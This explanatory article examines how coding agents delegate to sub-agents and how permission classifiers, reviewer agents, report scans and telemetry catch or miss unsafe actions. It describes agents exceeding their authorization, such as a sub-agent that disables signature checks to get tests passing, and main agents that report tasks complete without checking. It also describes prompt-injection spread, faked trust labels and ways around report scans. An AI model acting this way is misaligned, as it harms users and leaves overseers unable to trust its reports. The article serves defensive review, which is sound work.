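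If Codex cannot show an approval request to anyone, as in an unattended run, the action fails and the parent receives the error. In Claude Code, the result depends on the permission mode. In dontAsk mode, the call fails. In auto mode, Claude Code normally starts prompting again after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. An unattended run usually can't prompt anyone, so the blocked action doesn't run and Claude keeps working. In March 2026, Claude Code instead ended the run when it reached either limit. In both products, the parent may try another way to reach the same goal, so anyone reviewing an unattended run should check what happened after each denial.

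### No agent's message counts as approval

A parent agent might tell its sub-agent that the user has already approved an action. In Claude Code, a sub-agent treats its parent's messages as ordinary instructions, but no agent's message counts as the user's approval for a pending prompt or changes a sub-agent's permission settings. Only the permission system or the user's own messages can grant approval.

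The rule also covers reports. The parent receives each report under a header stating that any approval claimed in it is the sub-agent's own wording and has no authority from the user. Because the header is only text, the parent's model could give it too little weight. The permission checks are a firmer protection, since they still apply to every tool call the parent makes after reading the report.

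Hooks, plugins and remote apps can answer permission prompts in place of the user at the keyboard. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) shows that a party trusted only to answer prompts can end up changing the permission policy itself.

### Claude Code's classifier

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains which actions the auto mode classifier reviews in the user's place. Permission rules settle some calls first, and read-only actions and most edits inside the project go ahead without review. The classifier reviews the rest, mainly shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project.

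It checks a sub-agent's work at three points:

1. Before the sub-agent starts, it reviews the task message and can block the delegation.
2. While the sub-agent runs, it reviews each action that the earlier steps did not settle, using the main conversation's rules.
3. When the sub-agent finishes, it reviews the full history of actions and the report before the parent receives the report.

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the reason for the first check. In a sub-agent's conversation, the task message sits where the user's request would normally be, so any action in it looks authorized. If the main agent decides on its own to delete old branches and delegates the job, a classifier that reads only the sub-agent's conversation could conclude that the user requested the deletion. A classifier that runs at the moment of delegation can still detect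 that the main agent made the decision. Claude Code versions before 2.1.178 lacked this check.

The third check is for a sub-agent that began with a harmless task and then read hostile content. This check can only add a security warning to the top of the sub-agent's report. Claude Code still delivers the report, and by then the sub-agent's actions have already taken effect.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction files and most tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't argue for an action, and removes the results of tool calls so that hostile text in a file can't reach the classifier directly. As a result, the classifier can't always determine where a value came from. For example, if an agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up.

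A user can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier treats such a limit as a reason to block actions that would break it. But it finds the limit by rereading the conversation at every check, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session. A deny rule doesn't have this problem.

### Codex's reviewing agent

By default, Codex sends approval requests to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the alternative, in which a separate Codex agent decides. This agent reviews only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as a blocked network connection or an edit outside the permitted folders. Actions the sandbox already allows run without review. Sub-agents inherit the parent's approval settings, so their requests presumably go to the same reviewer, but OpenAI describes no separate check of the parent's task message or the sub-agent's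 report.

Unlike Claude Code's classifier, this reviewer can read tool results and run read-only checks. It could therefore confirm where the job number came from, but it is also exposed to hostile text in those results. Codex interrupts the turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a recent denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may refuse again. This permission is far narrower than a session-wide grant in Claude Code.

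### How often the reviewers are wrong

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates. The table combines Anthropic's March post with two later sources: Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and OpenAI's account of its reviewer, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The last row comes from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), which compared three products.

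| Reviewer | Actions it should have stopped | Wrongly approved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 1,053 dangerous commands from a study with paid testers | 11% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic's fixes | 7% | Anthropic |
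| Codex | synthetic actions that went beyond the user's intent | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex | synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code | out-of-scope actions under the original requests | 54–93% | *Explicit Authorization Scope* |

The 17% miss rate is the most realistic of Anthropic's figures but also the least certain. It amounts to about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has also since moved the classifier to a newer model. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorization. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorize overwriting the branch's history on the server. The classifier raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000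 ordinary tool calls.

The figures in the last row are much higher largely because of what counted as out of scope. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output, and a reviewer can hardly enforce unwritten rules. Stronger models and additional context did not consistently help. When the researchers reran the tasks with explicit rules, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions. Sub-agents are especially exposed to this problem because they may never receive even the limits the user did state.

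None of the published rates separates sub-agents' actions from the main agent's.

### What the 93% figure shows

Anthropic reported in a March post that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and linked this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August, the figure had risen to 97%.

These numbers show that prompts rarely stop an action. Users aren't necessarily careless, though, because most requests are probably harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. Codex's reviewing agent, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests in OpenAI's sample. The 93% figure also doesn't measure how many of the rejected requests were dangerous, or whether users answer differently when a sub-agent makes the request.

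The study in Anthropic's August article is much better evidence because it measured responses to a command known to be dangerous. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and Anthropic had an interest in the result. Still, to match the classifier, developers working on their own projects would have to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did.

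### Fewer prompts or more human approval

Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts make users less safe, because users find ways to avoid them. A sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that starts with `python`, and one configuration file always approved launching a second, unrestricted Codex. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode. A sandbox removes most of the need for prompts, however many sub-agents are running. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewing agent denied seven of the other 720.

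The argument for human approval is that a sandbox doesn't check whether anyone wanted an action. An agent allowed to write to a folder can also delete the wrong file there. Useful work also requires exceptions to the sandbox for actions such as deployments and pushes to shared repositories, where a mistake affects other people. A model can judge these requests, but red-teamers misled OpenAI's reviewer model into approving some commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a survey by Michael and Roesner, who found that commercial products often make users choose between burdensome manual approvals and model decisions with limited transparency.

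The evidence favors a sandbox for routine work and human approval for the few actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people. Claude Code supports this with ask rules; a rule for `git push`, for example, prompts the user even in auto and bypassPermissions modes. If such prompts are rare, the user is more likely to open the sub-agent's transcript before answering.

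## Tracing what a sub-agent is told and what it reports back

Permission checks decide whether an action runs, but which actions a sub-agent attempts depends on the text in its context window. That text includes the task message, project files, whatever the sub-agent has read since it started, and sometimes its parent's whole conversation. The sub-agent's report then enters the parent's context and can influence what the parent does next. To find where an odd command came from, a reviewer may have to trace the text passed in both directions between parent and sub-agent.

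### What a new sub-agent receives

The table shows what a Claude Code sub-agent has in its context when it starts, according to Anthropic. Plan is a built-in sub-agent, like Explore, and it gathers background for a plan.

| Material | Ordinary sub-agent | Explore or Plan | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | its own | its own | the parent's |
| Task message | yes | yes | yes |
| Earlier conversation and files already read | no | no | yes |
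| Instruction files (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md) | yes | no | the parent's copy |
| Snapshot of git status | yes | no | the parent's copy |
| Skills | full text of those its agent file preloads | none | those already in the conversation |
| Claude's own saved notes (auto memory) | no | no | the parent's copy |

The instruction files come from the developer's home folder, the project and the organization's managed policy, so the same sub-agent can follow different rules on two colleagues' machines. If an agent file sets `omitClaudeMd`, Claude Code normally leaves out all of these files except the managed policy.

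The context also changes after the sub-agent starts. When it works in a subfolder with its own CLAUDE.md, Claude Code loads that file too, even for Explore and Plan. The parent can send more messages while the sub-agent runs, so a reviewer who reads only the first task message may miss a later instruction.

A sub-agent can also start from older code than its parent. If its agent file gives it a separate copy of the repository, Claude Code by default creates that copy from the project's default branch, not from the commit the parent is working on. A sub-agent asked to check the parent's latest change could then examine code that lacks it and truthfully report no problem.

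### Restrictions that don't reach the sub-agent

A rule in CLAUDE.md, such as leaving the payments folder alone, reaches most sub-agents, but not Explore and Plan. Anthropic makes this exception for speed and cost, and argues that most rules needn't reach these two because the main agent still has those rules when it reads the results.

This works for rules about how to use a finding, but not for a rule against opening something. Suppose CLAUDE.md has a rule against reading the customer exports. Explore can't write files, but it can read the exports and put customer names in its report before the main agent can apply the rule.

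Anthropic recommends that users restate a rule when they ask for the delegation if the rule must reach such a sub-agent. The main agent still writes the task message, so it could weaken the rule or leave it out. In non-interactive runs, the flag `--append-subagent-system-prompt` is more reliable because it adds the same text to the system prompt of every sub-agent, including nested ones, except forks, which reuse the conversation's prompt. For a folder that no agent should open, a deny rule is better still because it applies whether or not the sub-agent was told about it.

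### Text that reaches too many sub-agents

Forks have the opposite problem, because they inherit context they don't need. Suppose the main agent has read a bug report with an injected instruction and printed an access token while debugging. If it then starts a fork to write unit tests, the fork has both in its context, although the tests need neither.

Each fork gives the injected text another chance to work. If a model acts on an injected instruction 2% of the time, and ten forks read it independently, the chance that at least one acts on it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The 2% is illustrative, and forks of one model with the same conversation probably behave more alike than independent readers would.

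Users can block forks while keeping other sub-agents by adding `Agent(fork)` to the session's deny rules. Claude Code also stops a fork from directly starting another fork. Less obviously, resuming a finished sub-agent also restores everything it read in its first run.

A fresh context keeps the injected text out of the sub-agent's view, but the parent writes the task message after reading the bug report. If the parent has come to believe, because of the injected instruction, that the project needs a configuration file attached, it may ask for the file in the task message. The sub-agent then has no sign that the request originated with an outsider.

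### A model of inheritance

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) studies how such problems spread. It assumes that an attacker already controls what one agent does, for example through prompt injection, and examines what the attacker can then reach through the other agents.

Their model is a tree with the main agent, a₀, at the top. E is the set of parent–child links, so (a, b) ∈ E means agent a started agent b. Every agent a has a role ρ(a), such as planning or retrieval, a memory m(a), which is the text it can use, and capabilities κ(a), such as starting or stopping other agents. For each role r, τ(r) is the set of tools and services the role may use. Each sub-agent has a memory mode, which determines whether it inherits all, part or none of its parent's memory.

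A secure system has to preserve three invariants, which are conditions that must always hold:

1. An agent may stop another only if it has the power to stop agents and is either the other agent's direct parent or the main agent: Terminate(a, b) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(a) ∧ ((a, b) ∈ E ∨ a = a₀).
2. A child's memory must stay within its memory mode. For a child b of parent a, this means m(b) ⊆ m(a) under full inheritance, m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b) under partial inheritance, where σ(a, b) is the part the parent selected, and m(b) = ∅ if it inherits nothing.
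3. A sub-agent may use only the resources that its role allows: Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)).

The second invariant requires that a child receive no more than its inheritance mode permits, whatever that mode is. A Claude Code fork inherits everything from its parent by design, so it satisfies the invariant even when the conversation contains an injected instruction. An ordinary Claude Code sub-agent is closest to partial inheritance, and the parent selects what to pass on when it writes the task message.

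Cai and colleagues also derive a worst case. If a hostile text ε is in the main agent's memory, and every new sub-agent copies its parent's whole memory, then every sub-agent b in the tree has ε in its memory m(b). In a tree of 39 sub-agents, one hostile web page would reach all 39. With partial inheritance, it would reach only the sub-agents whose parents pass it on.

### Four flaws in OpenClaw

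The researchers looked for violations in OpenClaw, the general personal agent affected by CVE-2026-44997. They give the version as 3.13, presumably 2026.3.13, which predates the fix. They ran it in a container with mostly default settings, turned on command-line access, and talked to the agents through a Discord server.

The first flaw is full memory inheritance. When OpenClaw gave a sub-agent its own lasting chat session, the sub-agent also received its parent's chat history and tool settings. To show this, the researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it start a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When they sent this sub-agent a message containing "popcorn", it read out the file too.

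The researchers had changed the file in the meantime, and the sub-agent reported the new contents. They take this to mean the inheritance is "live". More likely, the sub-agent got the rule once, when it started, and then read the file's current contents. The researchers themselves argue elsewhere in the paper that later changes to a parent's memory don't reach the child.

OpenClaw also didn't restrict sub-agents' access to resources by role. By default, every sub-agent had all tools except four for managing sessions. In the demonstration, a sub-agent started for an unrelated purpose ran a program disguised as an audio file and set it to start at every login. OpenClaw neither blocked these steps nor asked the user. Because the researchers gave the instructions directly, the test doesn't measure how easily a stranger's text could have produced the same result.

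A third flaw is stale context. A sub-agent works from a snapshot of its parent's memory, so it continues with the old version if the user corrects an instruction or somebody removes injected text from the parent. In the demonstration, the main agent read a file that said SAFE and recorded in a second file that it had verified this. Meanwhile, a sub-agent changed the first file to COMPROMISED, but the record of a successful check remained.

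This resembles the 25 lost drafts in the rulestack incident, where two agents also worked on the same files, each unaware of what the other was doing. Here the parent had the outdated information, so this doesn't test the more worrying case, in which a sub-agent keeps following an instruction after the parent has withdrawn it.

The fourth flaw lets one sub-agent stop another with the same parent. One sub-agent reported the price of Bitcoin every 30 minutes, and another updated it every ten seconds. When the researchers told the first to stop the second, it did, which violates the first invariant. They attribute this to the model's reasoning rather than a distinct tool call. But a model only produces text, so OpenClaw must have carried out some call to stop the second sub-agent, and a fix would have to cover that call. Claude Code's background sub-agents also have a tool for stopping tasks,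 and it would be worth testing whether they can use it on each other.

The paper argues that the flaws reinforce one another. For example, a sub-agent with too many tools could inherit an instruction to shut down the sub-agent monitoring it. However, the experiments tested each flaw separately.

### How far the findings apply to coding tools

The researchers repeated the tests with models from five other vendors: MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. All five showed the same behaviors, and the researchers conclude that changing the model does not fix a fault in the software around it. This is plausible, but they report neither success rates nor the number of trials, so a model that complied once in twenty attempts would count the same as one that always complied.

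The software seems to make a difference. Hermes and Agent Zero, two other open-source agents, start sub-agents only for single tasks, so the test in which a sub-agent with its own chat session stopped another doesn't apply to them. They also give each sub-agent a prompt written for its role instead of the whole conversation, so injected text spreads only if the parent includes it. Stale context remains a problem in both, and neither enforces tool limits by role, although Hermes asks the user to confirm commands that contain certain keywords. Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to missing features. Either project could acquire OpenClaw's problems if it adds lasting sub-agent sessions.

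Coding tools have much in common with these agents. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven systems, including Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, Hermes and OpenClaw. It describes all eleven in terms of the same seven parts, among them memory, permissions and orchestration, but treats OpenClaw as a contrast case because it isn't mainly for software engineering. It also finds that the tools increasingly copy one another's features. So the four flaws are a reasonable checklist for a coding tool, but each one needs its own test.

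In Claude Code, only forks have full inheritance. Missing resource control is a more realistic concern, because an agent file with only a name and a description produces a sub-agent with nearly all the usual tools. Permission checks still apply to its calls. Stale context is probably the flaw that applies most closely to Claude Code. A parent can send a correction to a running sub-agent, but it must first detect that one is needed.

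### Filtering memory and withdrawing it later

Cai and colleagues propose two defenses for memory and a capability registry to control tools and termination. They explain how each would have stopped the demonstrations but do not report testing any of the three.

The first is a filter based on the sub-agent's role. The system divides the parent's memory into segments and labels each one by sensitivity, for example as public, task-local or privileged. A new sub-agent gets only the segments its role is cleared for:

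m(b) = {s ∈ m(a) : ℓ(s) ⊑ ρ(b)}

Here ℓ(s) is the label of segment s, and ⊑ means "at or below the clearance of". The popcorn rule would be task-local to the main agent's session, and the joke-telling sub-agent would not have clearance for it.

The paper leaves the accuracy of the labels to future work, but even accurate labels might not be enough. They measure how sensitive a text is, and injected text usually isn't sensitive. A hostile page on the open web would presumably count as public and reach every sub-agent. The filter could well remove the user's instruction to leave the payments folder alone, because that instruction is in the same conversation as the popcorn rule. A coding tool would also need to label who wrote each segment, so that it always passes on the user's restrictions but not a stranger's text.

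The second defense is a log that agents can add to but not edit. When a parent changes or withdraws a segment, the system adds a timestamped entry. Before a sub-agent acts on something it received, it checks the log for a later withdrawal. This would let a parent neutralize injected text in a sub-agent that is already running.

As written, the validity test checks only for withdrawals. The paper's explanation of how the log would have caught the SAFE file depends on an update entry, so a working version would have to check for both. The model might also ignore the log, so the paper suggests a stronger version in which the software blocks any write based on outdated information. Injected text can be withdrawn only after someone notices it. If the sub-agent has already restated it in its own notes, withdrawing the original segment may not affect the new wording.

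### What comes back in a report

A sub-agent's report may describe unfinished work. If a sub-agent reaches its turn limit, Claude Code marks the output as partial. If an API error ends a background sub-agent, Claude Code marks the sub-agent as failed but still passes on its last output. These notices matter in a security review because "no problems found" means little if the sub-agent stopped halfway through the files.

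Reports can also contain text from outside. A sub-agent that quotes a web page puts the page's words into the context of a parent that never opened it. Claude Code therefore scans each final report for certain patterns before the parent reads it:

| Text in the report | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| An imitation of the tags Claude Code uses for its own reminders | inserts a backslash and adds a warning line at the top |
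| A line that looks like the start of another speaker's turn | inserts a backslash |
| A mention of a permission setting such as `bypassPermissions` | adds a warning line at the top |
| A request in ordinary words, such as to attach a configuration file | no documented change |

The backslash makes the imitation read as ordinary text, so the parent is less likely to mistake it for a message from the user or from Claude Code. The warning line marks the report as matching an "instruction-shaped" pattern. The scan never deletes or rewords anything, and it doesn't check whether the text is malicious.

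As Anthropic says, the scan is no substitute for restricting what a sub-agent can reach. An attacker may need only a polite request in plain English, which contains none of the patterns the scan looks for. A legitimate review of a project's permission settings will probably mention `bypassPermissions` and trigger the warning. If most warnings are false alarms like this, the next one gives the parent's model little evidence of an attack.

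Auto mode adds other checks. According to Anthropic, a separate probe on its servers scans tool results and flags suspicious content before Claude reads it, which may keep hostile text out of a report. If the classifier that reviews finished sub-agents is unavailable, Claude Code delivers the report with a note that the parent should verify the work. The classifier's default rules allow messages between agents in the same session, which makes sense for ordinary coordination but means that such a message is not in itself a reason to block anything.

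The report scan covers only the report. If a sub-agent saves a hostile passage in a file and the parent later opens that file, the passage arrives as an ordinary tool result. If the sub-agent can write to an instruction file, the passage could reach every later sub-agent that loads that file. Notes in a sub-agent's persistent memory can last even longer, until someone cleans them up.

### How labels affect trust in a sub-agent

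When several sub-agents report, the main agent has to decide whose advice to follow. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the main agent relies on the evidence or on the label each sub-agent displays. This matters for security because an attacker may be able to fake a label.

The TrustFork benchmark gives a main agent four sub-agents. Three work for the user, and the fourth has a private goal of ignoring risks, carrying out an attack built into the task, or gaining control over the work. The main agent can't change files itself, so a sub-agent has to make every change.

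The labels give each sub-agent's model, its tier (frontier or cheaper), or whether it belongs to the same model family as the main agent. They are true in some tasks, swapped or reversed in others, and hidden in still others. The main agent must consult at least one sub-agent, exactly two, or all four. The researchers tested 16 combinations of eight main-agent models and three open-source tools (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi), but did not test Claude Code. Of 30,240 runs on 1,890 tasks, 27,826 were valid.

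The family label had the largest effect. Reversing the true labels raised the share of tasks in which the main agent obtained the risky response from 25.9% to 74.6%. The share in which the risky sub-agent's response determined what the system did rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%.

The paper attributes such shifts to the labels alone, but some of the jump from 25.9% to 74.6% could come from the models behind the labels. Seven ways of showing labels, three private goals and three consultation rules make 63 combinations, and each scenario has 63 tasks, so each combination uses only one of the benchmark's four line-ups of models. Testing all four would take 252 tasks per scenario. In the paper's own side-by-side examples, the line-up changes along with the label.

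One worked case shows how false labels can affect what sub-agents are allowed to do. A user asked for more disk space, and the system had a cleaning program that deletes every folder named "cache". A sub-agent from the main agent's own family was falsely labeled as an outsider and was only allowed to inspect the program. Another sub-agent, falsely labeled as family, carried out the deletions. A third checked the result, and the main agent declared the job a success.

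### Contradicting evidence often comes too late

When another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the main agent still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases. This figure is the average of the 16 systems' rates, which ranged from 48.0% to 100%. It does not cover runs without a contradiction, which were common. The paper counts only 760 runs in which the risky sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction, fewer than 50 per system on average, so the rates for individual systems may be quite uncertain. A DeepSeek model judged the runs and agreed with human experts on this measure in 92.7% of a sample of 96.

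Consulting all four sub-agents under OpenCode cut the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the rate at which the risk spread fell by only five percentage points. A safer response was available in 84.0% of the tasks where one response recommended something dangerous, but it decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

Timing may explain part of this. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when a correction came before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it came afterwards. The runs also differed in other ways, so these figures don't prove that correcting earlier would have reduced the spread by as much. Once the dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

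In one run, the user asked for notes from a web page that contained an injected instruction to change a phone number in another file. All four sub-agents read the page, and one identified the injection, but another had already changed the number. The sub-agent that changed it then wrote good notes, and the main agent reported the task as complete without checking the other file. A report about the notes could be accurate and still omit the change to the phone number.

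A checker can also miss a problem because its parent asked it to check something else. In another run, a sub-agent wrote a rule into a memory file telling agents to skip permission checks for system folders. The main agent had a second sub-agent verify the rule's wording and position, and both were correct. No agent checked whether the rule was safe, and it was still in the file at the end of the run.

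### Hiding labels, proving them or checking first

Mao and colleagues tried three defenses with one model, Minimax-M3. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 scores (eight measures in each of three tools). But the score for harm at the end of the run got slightly worse in OpenCode and Pi, so hiding labels seems to improve the process more reliably than the result.

Proving that the labels were genuine increased final harm in all three tools, though only slightly in OpenClaw. A true label shows which model a sub-agent runs on, but not whether its instructions are safe or whether it has read anything hostile. The proof may make the main agent trust the sub-agent more than it should.

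Requiring a check before any change improved six of the eight measures in OpenCode and in Pi, but worsened six in OpenClaw. In its normal setup, OpenClaw showed the main agent a safer response in 20.0% of tasks, compared with 65.6% in OpenCode, so there was often little to check against. The check also increased the time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

In Claude Code, the closest equivalent to these labels is the description in an agent file, which the main agent uses to choose a sub-agent. Whoever writes the file can describe the sub-agent as an expert security reviewer, and a cloned repository can contain such a file. TrustFork didn't test descriptions, so their effect on trust is unknown, but it makes sense to read them as claims by the file's author. The results support having a second sub-agent, preferably on a model from another family, review a risky change before the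 first edit. The risky response was still preferred in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from the same family, compared with 3.3% after a correction from another family.

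## Reconstructing a delegated run from its records

A security review often starts with a changed file, and the reviewer must find out which agent changed it and on whose instruction. The reviewer can usually identify the agent, because agents act through tool calls, which the host stores. Tracing the instruction is harder, because a model may have reworded it at every layer of the delegation tree.

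### From the changed file to the user's request

Claude Code keeps the transcripts of the main agent and of each sub-agent as separate files in the developer's home folder. With those files, the procedure is:

1. Copy the session's files before starting Claude Code again on that machine, because a new session can trigger the cleanup that deletes old transcripts.
2. Use git to find the commit that introduced the change.
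3. Search the transcripts from the period before the commit for the tool call that made the change, and check its result to confirm that it ran.
4. Read the agent's ID from the name of the transcript file.
5. Read the sub-agent's task message and every other message it received before the call.
6. Search the other transcripts for the same ID. The parent's transcript has the Agent call that started the sub-agent.
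7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 for each parent until the trail reaches the main agent's transcript, then read the user's request.

Step 3 can fail if the sub-agent changed the file with a shell command. A search for the file's name finds calls to the Edit tool, but it misses commands that run a script or code formatter without naming the file. The reviewer then has to list the commands that ran shortly before the commit and try the most likely ones in a throwaway copy of the repository.

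Step 6 works because a parent receives its sub-agent's ID. According to Anthropic, however, the built-in Explore and Plan sub-agents return no ID, so for them the reviewer has to match the text of the task message.

The instruction may also have come from another sub-agent or the user instead of the parent. A sub-agent with the SendMessage tool can resume another one that has already finished, and the user can open a sub-agent's transcript and message it directly, so step 5 covers every message before the call.

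### An invented case with three layers

Suppose a reviewer notices that `deploy/settings.yaml` no longer requires signed packages. A few days earlier, a developer had asked Claude Code to upgrade the payment library. The main agent started a sub-agent called upgrade-lead, which started test-fixer, which started config-editor. The table lists the reviewer's questions and the record to check for each one.

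| Question | Record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| When did the change enter the repository? | git history | Tuesday at 14:20, under the developer's name |
| Which agent made the commit? | upgrade-lead's transcript | upgrade-lead ran `git commit` |
| Which agent changed the file? | config-editor's transcript | an Edit call at 14:05 turned the signature check off |
| What was its instruction? | config-editor's task message | turn off signature checking in that file |
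| Which agent wrote that message? | test-fixer's transcript | test-fixer's Agent call returned config-editor's ID |
| What was test-fixer's own task? | test-fixer's task message | fix 14 failing tests without changing application code |
| What was upgrade-lead's task? | upgrade-lead's task message | upgrade the library, get the tests passing and commit |
| What did the user ask for? | main agent's transcript | upgrade the payment library and get the tests passing |

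Git would have shown only the developer's name. The transcripts show that test-fixer told config-editor to make the edit, and that upgrade-lead only committed what it found in the folder. Neither the user nor upgrade-lead mentioned signatures, so the user authorized only an upgrade.

The reviewer should also read what each sub-agent reported to the agent that spawned it. Test-fixer's report is in upgrade-lead's transcript. If test-fixer reported only that all 14 tests pass, upgrade-lead could not have learned about the changed setting from the report, but it could have seen it by looking at the changes before committing them.

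### What Claude Code stores and when it disappears

Claude Code stores each sub-agent's transcript as `agent-{agentId}.jsonl` in a folder for the session. A metadata file with the same ID, ending in `.meta.json`, records the sub-agent's name if it has one. Anthropic doesn't document a parent field in that file, and the documented path doesn't identify the parent, so the arrangement of the files doesn't show which agent spawned which.

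A long-running sub-agent's transcript may also contain compaction markers, which show where Claude Code replaced a full conversation with a summary so that the model could continue. Each marker records what triggered the compaction and how many tokens the context held before it (167,189 in Anthropic's example). After a marker, the model was working from the summary, so an instruction that appears earlier in the file may no longer have been in its context. Compacting the main conversation doesn't change the sub-agents' transcripts.

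The live display can't replace these files because it shows a background sub-agent for only 30 seconds after it stops running. If the sub-agent finishes successfully, Claude Code removes its row from the panel at once but keeps it in the `/tasks` list for 30 seconds. If it fails or the user stops it, the row stays in the panel for 30 seconds but the entry leaves the list.

By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days, so a change discovered in a quarterly audit may have no transcript left. The `cleanupPeriodDays` setting changes this period. According to Anthropic's *claude directory*, a user can also delete a project's records with `claude purge`, and the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SKIP_PROMPT_HISTORY` stops Claude Code from writing transcripts at all. Since version 2.1.248, however, Claude Code normally keeps transcripts from the desktop app regardless of age.

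Keeping transcripts longer helps investigators but increases the risk of exposing sensitive data. Transcripts are unencrypted plain text and contain whatever passed through a tool, so if a sub-agent reads a file of passwords, its transcript will contain them too. Anthropic therefore suggests a shorter retention period. A sensible compromise is to copy the transcripts of important runs to a restricted store and let the originals expire.

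### Which telemetry fields link a call to an agent

Claude Code can also export records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending data about a program's activity to a monitoring system. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, these records include events and traces. Events are single log entries, such as one for each finished tool call. Traces consist of spans, each of which times one operation and is nested under the operation that caused it. Both are off by default, and traces are a beta feature that must be enabled separately.

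| Field | Where it appears | What it links |
|---|---|---|
| `tool_use_id` | transcripts, hook input, tool events, tool spans | the records of one tool call |
| `agent_id` | hook input, spans | a call to the sub-agent that made it |
| `parent_agent_id` | spans | a sub-agent to its parent |
| `prompt.id` | events, and hook input as `prompt_id` | activity to a user's prompt |
| `workflow.run_id` | events, spans | activity to one run of a scripted workflow |

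When tracing is on, following the edit back to the main agent takes a few lookups in the invented example. The edit's span contains the IDs of config-editor and its parent, test-fixer. Spans from test-fixer contain upgrade-lead's ID as the parent ID. Spans from upgrade-lead have no parent ID because the main agent started it. The main agent's spans have neither an agent ID nor a parent ID.

If only events are exported, a reviewer can't trace an edit to a specific agent from the export alone, because the documented fields of a tool event don't include an agent ID. Anthropic's sample configuration for security monitoring exports only events. The reviewer can see that a session under the developer's account edited the file, but has to use `tool_use_id` to find the call in a transcript. If that transcript expired after 30 days, the reviewer can still prove the edit from the central log but can't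 tell which agent made it. An organization that wants to attribute actions to sub-agents after a month needs traces, hook records or saved transcripts.

The `prompt.id` field may link a background sub-agent's actions to the wrong prompt. Anthropic describes the field as linking a prompt with all events until the next prompt. Read literally, this means that if the user enters a new prompt while config-editor is still working, config-editor's later actions could appear under the new prompt. Testing the installed version before relying on the field would show whether this happens.

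### What the export omits by default

Even with telemetry on, most of the text a reviewer needs is missing unless someone has asked for it in advance.

| Content | Default | Setting that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | length only | `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` |
| Model's responses | length only | `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` |
| Commands, file paths and other tool arguments | omitted | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` |
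| Full tool inputs and outputs, in traces | omitted | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` |
| Whole requests to the model and its replies | omitted | `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` |

A task message is an argument of the Agent tool, so it falls under the third row. At that setting, Claude Code truncates any argument value longer than 512 characters. A careful parent may well write a task message of several paragraphs and put the restrictions at the end, where truncation would remove them from the event. The last two settings allow about 60 KB per item or, for whole requests, untruncated files on disk. They also send source code and any secrets in it to the monitoring system.

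Approval records have a similar gap. Each permission decision has a source, such as a hook or the user's answer to a prompt. The source `config` covers permission rules, the permission mode and any earlier session-wide grant from the user, but the event doesn't show which of them applied. If a developer in an interactive session lets test-runner run `npm test` for the rest of the session, every later `npm test` from any agent has the source `config`. The reviewer has to look back through the session to find the original answer.

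### Building a log with hooks

Hooks allow more flexible logging than the built-in export. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* lists SubagentStart and SubagentStop events, which can trigger a script when a sub-agent starts or finishes. Hooks on tool calls receive the sub-agent's ID and type, so one script can log every call and the agent that made it. The fields common to all hooks don't include the parent's ID, so the log also has to record each Agent call and its result to show which agent started which.

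According to *HOOKS README*, an unofficial list, SubagentStop also passes the sub-agent's last message and the path of its transcript. A script could use the path to copy the transcript elsewhere as soon as the sub-agent finishes. Another hook, PreCompact, can save a copy before each compaction.

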